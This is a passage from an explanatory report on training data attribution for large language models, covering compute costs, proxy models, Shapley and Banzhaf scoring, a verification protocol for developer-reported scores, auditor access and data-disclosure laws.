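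Researchers developed the retraining methods on models that take almost no time to train. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) reports that they trained three million small image classifiers for the original datamodels. If each took a minute on a chip rented for $2 an hour, training them all would cost $100,000. Three million training runs the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.5 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual economic output.

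Some models are much cheaper to train. Epoch AI reports that comments from Anthropic suggest Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. A hundred retrainings would then cost a few billion dollars.

Retraining an old model also becomes easier as data centers grow. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects one site to be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That site could retrain GPT-4 a hundred times in about two weeks, but GPT-4 would be nearly five years old by then.

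### One more pass over the data

Gradient-based methods avoid repeated training. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) worked out what these methods would require for a frontier model. The developer computes a gradient for every training sequence, compresses it to about 16,000 numbers and stores the result. To investigate a behaviour, the developer computes a compressed gradient for it and searches for the stored gradients that match best.

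Calculating all the gradients takes about as much compute as pretraining, so it would cost roughly another $490 million for Grok 4. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the compressed gradients of 60 billion sequences would fill about one petabyte, which is correct if each number takes one byte. The developer can then reuse these stored gradients for every later question.

A developer can avoid the extra pass by saving gradients during training, but those gradients describe the model at each step, not the finished model. If the 8% overhead of In-Run Data Shapley held for Grok 4, it would add about $40 million. The larger problem is accuracy, which was low in tests on pretrained language models.

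### Ten sources instead of a million documents

An auditor can reduce the number of players by treating each data source as a single player, although grouping changes what the values measure. With ten sources, such as code, books, news and scientific papers, exact Shapley values need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ queries. Training a full-scale model for each query would cost about $500 billion in total. The auditor can train small proxy models instead.

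If each proxy uses a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, all 1,024 together use about a tenth of one full run. By a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a ten-thousandth is enough to train a proxy with 20 billion parameters, and a millionth is enough for one with 2 billion.

| Compute per proxy | Cost per proxy | Exact values, 10 sources | Exact values, 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
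| A ten-thousandth of a full run | $49,000 | $50 million | $51 billion |
| A millionth of a full run | $490 | $500,000 | $510 million |

Sampling keeps the cost down when there are more sources. For 20 sources, 100 random orders require at most 2,000 proxies, which cost about $1 million at the smaller size.

The auditor must also decide how much text to train each proxy on. If every proxy trains on the same number of tokens, the Shapley values measure the effect of the mixture, but if proxies with fewer sources train on less text, the values also measure the effect of quantity. A proxy can need so little text that even one source has more than enough, while the full model may use nearly all the text available. A source that is valuable for its size could then look unimportant.

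### Whether small models predict large ones

A proxy is useful only if the sources that matter most to it also matter most to the large model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) relies on this assumption to price data sources, but says it is "not guaranteed" to hold across model sizes, architectures, tasks or training methods. The paper uses a logistic regression on word counts as its proxy and estimates Shapley values from 64 random orders of the sources.

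The researchers' tests are very small and do not include a large language model. Rankings from leave-one-out effects agreed closely with the measured usefulness of the sources, but both were calculated from the same proxy model, so, as the researchers point out, the agreement shows only that the method is consistent with itself. To estimate effects in a larger model, they multiply each source's effect by a factor that depends on the two models' sizes. This factor is the same for every source, so it cannot correct the order if the proxy model ranks the sources wrongly.

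The evidence is better for proxies that resemble the target model. In 2025, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues found that small and large language models generally responded alike to changes in training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested proxies for scoring individual training examples. A proxy from the same architecture family, such as transformers, approximated the target's scores well even when it was larger or smaller than the target. Proxies with randomly chosen, mismatched architectures failed, even when the researchers trained them to imitate the target's outputs.

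Even untrained networks gave informative scores. This helps an auditor with little compute, but it also raises doubts about the linear datamodeling score. Most audits examine one particular trained model, and Zhang and colleagues note that this measure, which relies on many retrained models, can't show how well a method explains a particular one.

An auditor can train proxies of several sizes and check whether the ranking of sources stops changing as the proxies get larger. A stable ranking would be reasonable evidence for a broad ability, such as predicting medical text. It would be much weaker evidence for a behaviour that only large models show, because every proxy would score zero. The auditor could instead measure how well the proxies predict written examples of the behaviour, but a source that helps a small model predict such text may not be what leads a large model to act that way.

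The most direct test is to retrain the large model without the source that the proxies rank highest. For Grok 4, testing one source this way would cost another $490 million.

### Checking a developer's scores

The developer has the data, the code and the compute, but may have an interest in the result. Karchmer and colleagues designed a protocol that lets an auditor check a developer's attribution scores without trusting the developer or repeating all the work. In interactive proof terms, the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier.

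The scores are the weights of a linear predictor with a constant term, as in datamodels. The protocol measures the predictor's accuracy by its mean squared error over random subsets that include each document independently with probability $p$.

An auditor can check the scores by training models on random subsets of the documents and measuring the scores' prediction error. The number of trainings needed to measure this error within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, however many documents there are. But the auditor also needs to know the smallest error a linear predictor could achieve. In the earlier example with coded instructions, the best scores for $p = 1/2$ are 3/4 for document A and 1/4 for each key, with an error of 1/16, or about 0.063. If the developer halves every score and adjusts the constant, the error rises to about 0.105. An auditor who measures 0.105 can't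 tell whether the developer has altered the scores or the documents interact in ways that no linear predictor can capture.

A developer who pays data owners in proportion to their scores would halve its payments this way. It could also raise the scores of favoured owners slightly, with little effect on the error.

The auditor therefore needs to estimate the smallest possible error without computing the best scores. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues found a way to do this in 2022. The auditor draws a random subset, then makes a second one by redrawing each document's membership with probability $1-\rho$. The larger $\rho$ is, the more similar the two subsets are. The auditor trains a model on each and multiplies the two results. The average product over many such pairs is

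$$h(\rho) = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \dots$$

Here $B_0$ is the square of the average result, $B_1$ is the variance from the separate effects of single documents, and each later $B_k$ is the variance from interactions among $k$ documents. A linear predictor can capture only the first two terms, so its smallest possible error is $h(1) - B_0 - B_1$. In the coded-instructions example, $h(\rho) = (9 + 11\rho + 3\rho^2 + \rho^3)/64$, so this error is $(24 - 9 - 11)/64 = 1/16$, as before. In practice, the auditor estimates $h$ at a few values of $\rho$ and fits a curve to find $B_0$ and $B_1$.

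Doing this alone would take the auditor a number of trainings proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$. The protocol shifts most of them to the developer:

1. The auditor draws the pairs of subsets, picks a random seed for each subset and sends them all to the developer. The auditor also secretly marks some of the subsets for checking, a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset with the given seed, then returns the models and the attribution scores.
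3. The auditor retrains the marked models and rejects the scores if any of them differ from the developer's.
4. The auditor uses the returned models to estimate the smallest possible error. To measure the actual error of the scores, the auditor trains new models on other random subsets, again a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The auditor accepts the scores if their error is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above the estimated minimum.

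The spot checks will probably catch at least one falsified model if the developer falsifies many, and falsifying only a few barely changes the estimated minimum. Karchmer and colleagues prove that, even if the developer has unlimited computing power, the auditor will accept scores more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best with probability at most $\delta$, a small value the auditor chooses.

The auditor needs $O(\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2)$ training runs, a number that does not grow with the number of documents. The auditor can also test the same models for several behaviours, and the number of runs then grows only logarithmically with the number of behaviours. Cryptographic proofs of computation, by contrast, can show that the developer ran a particular program, but not that the resulting scores are close to the best ones.

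### What acceptance guarantees

The number of trainings is still large. Suppose the auditor chooses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and that squared errors lie between 0 and 1. The proof requires measuring the error of the scores to within $\varepsilon/4$, with a failure probability of at most $\delta/4$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$\frac{\ln(2/0.0125)}{2 \times 0.025^2} \approx 4{,}060$$

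trainings, before any spot checks. At Grok 4's price, they would cost $2 trillion. Even if a hundred were enough, $49 billion is beyond any auditor's budget. With proxies that use a millionth of the compute, 4,060 trainings would cost about $2 million, but the auditor would then be certifying scores for the proxies.

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is also too loose for the coded-instructions example. Halving the scores raises the error by only 0.043, so the halved scores would probably pass. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.04 would guarantee a high chance of catching them, but would also raise the number of training runs to about 25,000.

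Detecting a change to a single document's score takes far more trainings. With $p = 1/2$, changing a score of $w$ to zero raises the error by $w^2/4$. For a score of 0.1, the increase is 0.0025, and an auditor who set $\varepsilon$ to match would need about 6.5 million trainings. The number of trainings doesn't depend on the size of the dataset if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, but individual scores are usually smaller in a larger dataset, so detecting a change to one of them requires a smaller $\varepsilon$ and therefore more trainings.

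The protocol also does not certify Shapley values. When each document is included in a subset independently with probability $p = 1/2$, the best scores are the Banzhaf values, as with datamodels. The proof requires documents to be included independently, but the regression that gives Shapley values uses subsets where they are not.

Spot checks work best if training is reproducible, so that the same data and seed always produce the same model. But parallel computation on many chips can introduce small differences. Karchmer and colleagues suggest checking whether the models' outputs or losses match within a tolerance, though a looser tolerance makes it easier for a dishonest developer to cheat.

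The auditor and the developer also have to agree on the training set in advance. If the developer leaves out a source, the protocol can still accept scores that are correct for the remaining data, because it does not check which data the released model learned from.

Xu and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the developer computes a hash of every document, a short code that changes if the document does. It then hashes these codes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single code represents the whole dataset. Publishing that code before training would prevent the developer from quietly changing its list of documents later. With a million documents, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular document is on the list. However, Xu and colleagues say that these records do not show that the developer carried out the training or valuation correctly.

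Karchmer and colleagues note that the protocol also works for model components. Each query there is a forward pass, so an auditor could easily run thousands of checks. But an auditor who has the weights needed for spot checks could usually compute the scores without the developer's help.

### The access an auditor needs

| Kind of audit | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Retraining on subsets | Training data, training code and enough compute |
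| Gradient scores | Training data and weights, preferably with checkpoints and the optimizer's running averages |
| Values from a single run | Permission to modify the training run, and an example of the behaviour before it starts |
| Proxy models | Training data and the architecture family |
| Components | Weights, or a service that switches off chosen components |
| Checking the developer's scores | Training data, training code and compute for the spot checks |

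Every method except the one for components requires access to the training data, directly or through the developer. Zhang and colleagues study several levels of access to the target model, including none, but always assume that the auditor has the full training set. Without it, an outsider can try to infer whether a document was used in training, but that does not measure the document's effect.

Commercial language-model services do not disclose their training data, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026). Many also keep their weights private and let outsiders submit only prompts. An auditor with that access can measure $v(N)$, the behaviour of the model trained on all the data, but cannot measure the value of any other coalition.

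Some developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. Outsiders can then study the model's components and compute a gradient score for any text they have, but they cannot tell how that score compares with the scores of the unpublished documents.

Several nonprofit projects publish all of their models' training data, which lets outsiders audit those models much more thoroughly. The software available to outsiders has also improved. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, includes the first public implementation of MAGIC, which calculates exact derivatives through a whole training run. Such tools do not help outsiders audit a commercial model whose training data is secret.

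Cheng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers answer attribution queries about selected documents, or name the source of an influential document without releasing its text. The protocol by Karchmer and colleagues could let an outsider check these answers, but it requires the outsider to train models on the developer's data. The developer could allow this under a confidentiality agreement, for example on computers in its own data center.

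### Predictions from 2024

In June 2024, Cheng and colleagues expected efficient and accurate attribution for frontier models to take two to five years, or until between mid-2026 and mid-2029. By late 2026, published work had made more progress on efficiency than on accuracy. Researchers had run gradient methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, but the largest model Dagli and colleagues used to test predictions about pretraining had 1.38 billion. Developers may have better unpublished results.

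Cheng and colleagues also expected most developers to keep attribution for internal use, where it could help them improve their models. Public access could expose developers to lawsuits over how they collected data and reveal their methods to competitors. This explanation still fits the secrecy that Wührl and colleagues described two years later. In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for pretraining decisions. That use would also benefit developers, but the argument is not evidence of how widely they use the methods.

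Third, they predicted that governments were "highly unlikely" to require public access to training data or to attribution. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, as Zhang and colleagues describe, but a summary is much less than access to the data itself.

### Disclosure without attribution

The EU summary describes a model's training data, but the provider does not have to measure how any part of that data affected the model. An auditor could use the summary to decide which sources to treat as players, but would still need the data itself to train even a proxy model.

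Two bills in the US Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 and the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, would have required companies to report their data sources to government bodies, but not to measure how that data affected their models' behaviour. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Disclosure may be enough for some purposes. Wührl and colleagues point out that blanket licences can pay some creators without detailed attribution, but creators who want recognition need the system to name them. They propose that creators, users and companies negotiate what each kind of use requires.

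A rule requiring causal attribution would have to be much more specific than a disclosure rule. It would have to define the players, the score for the behaviour, the set of alternative training runs and the acceptable error. If the rule left these choices to the developer, the developer could pick the combination that gave the most convenient answer, and even a perfect check of the arithmetic would not reveal that choice.
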